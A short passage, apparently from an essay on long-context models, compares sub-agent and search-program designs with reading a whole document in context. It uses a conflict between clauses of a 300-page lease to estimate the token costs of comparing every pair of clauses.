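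The main model also depends on reports it can't easily check. In *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), which tests a related design on Oolong, a sub-agent returns only its final answer to the model that called it, not the text it read. That is fine for a label such as "spam", but riskier when a detail that seems unimportant in one part of a document turns out to matter because of another part.

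The conflict in the lease is an example of this, because asking whether any two clauses conflict gives a search program no word to look for. Summaries may not help, since a summary of clause 12 might mention the right to sublet but omit who would live in the premises, which clause 88 restricts. A program could instead have a model compare the full text of every pair of clauses. For a 300-page lease with 200 clauses and about 120,000 tokens, the model would read each clause 199 times, or roughly 24 million tokens. Sorting the clauses by subject and comparing only those within each group would reduce the reading, but the program would find this conflict only if subletting and occupation were in the same group. A model with the whole lease in its context window reads each clause once and has both clauses available, although it may still fail to connect them.
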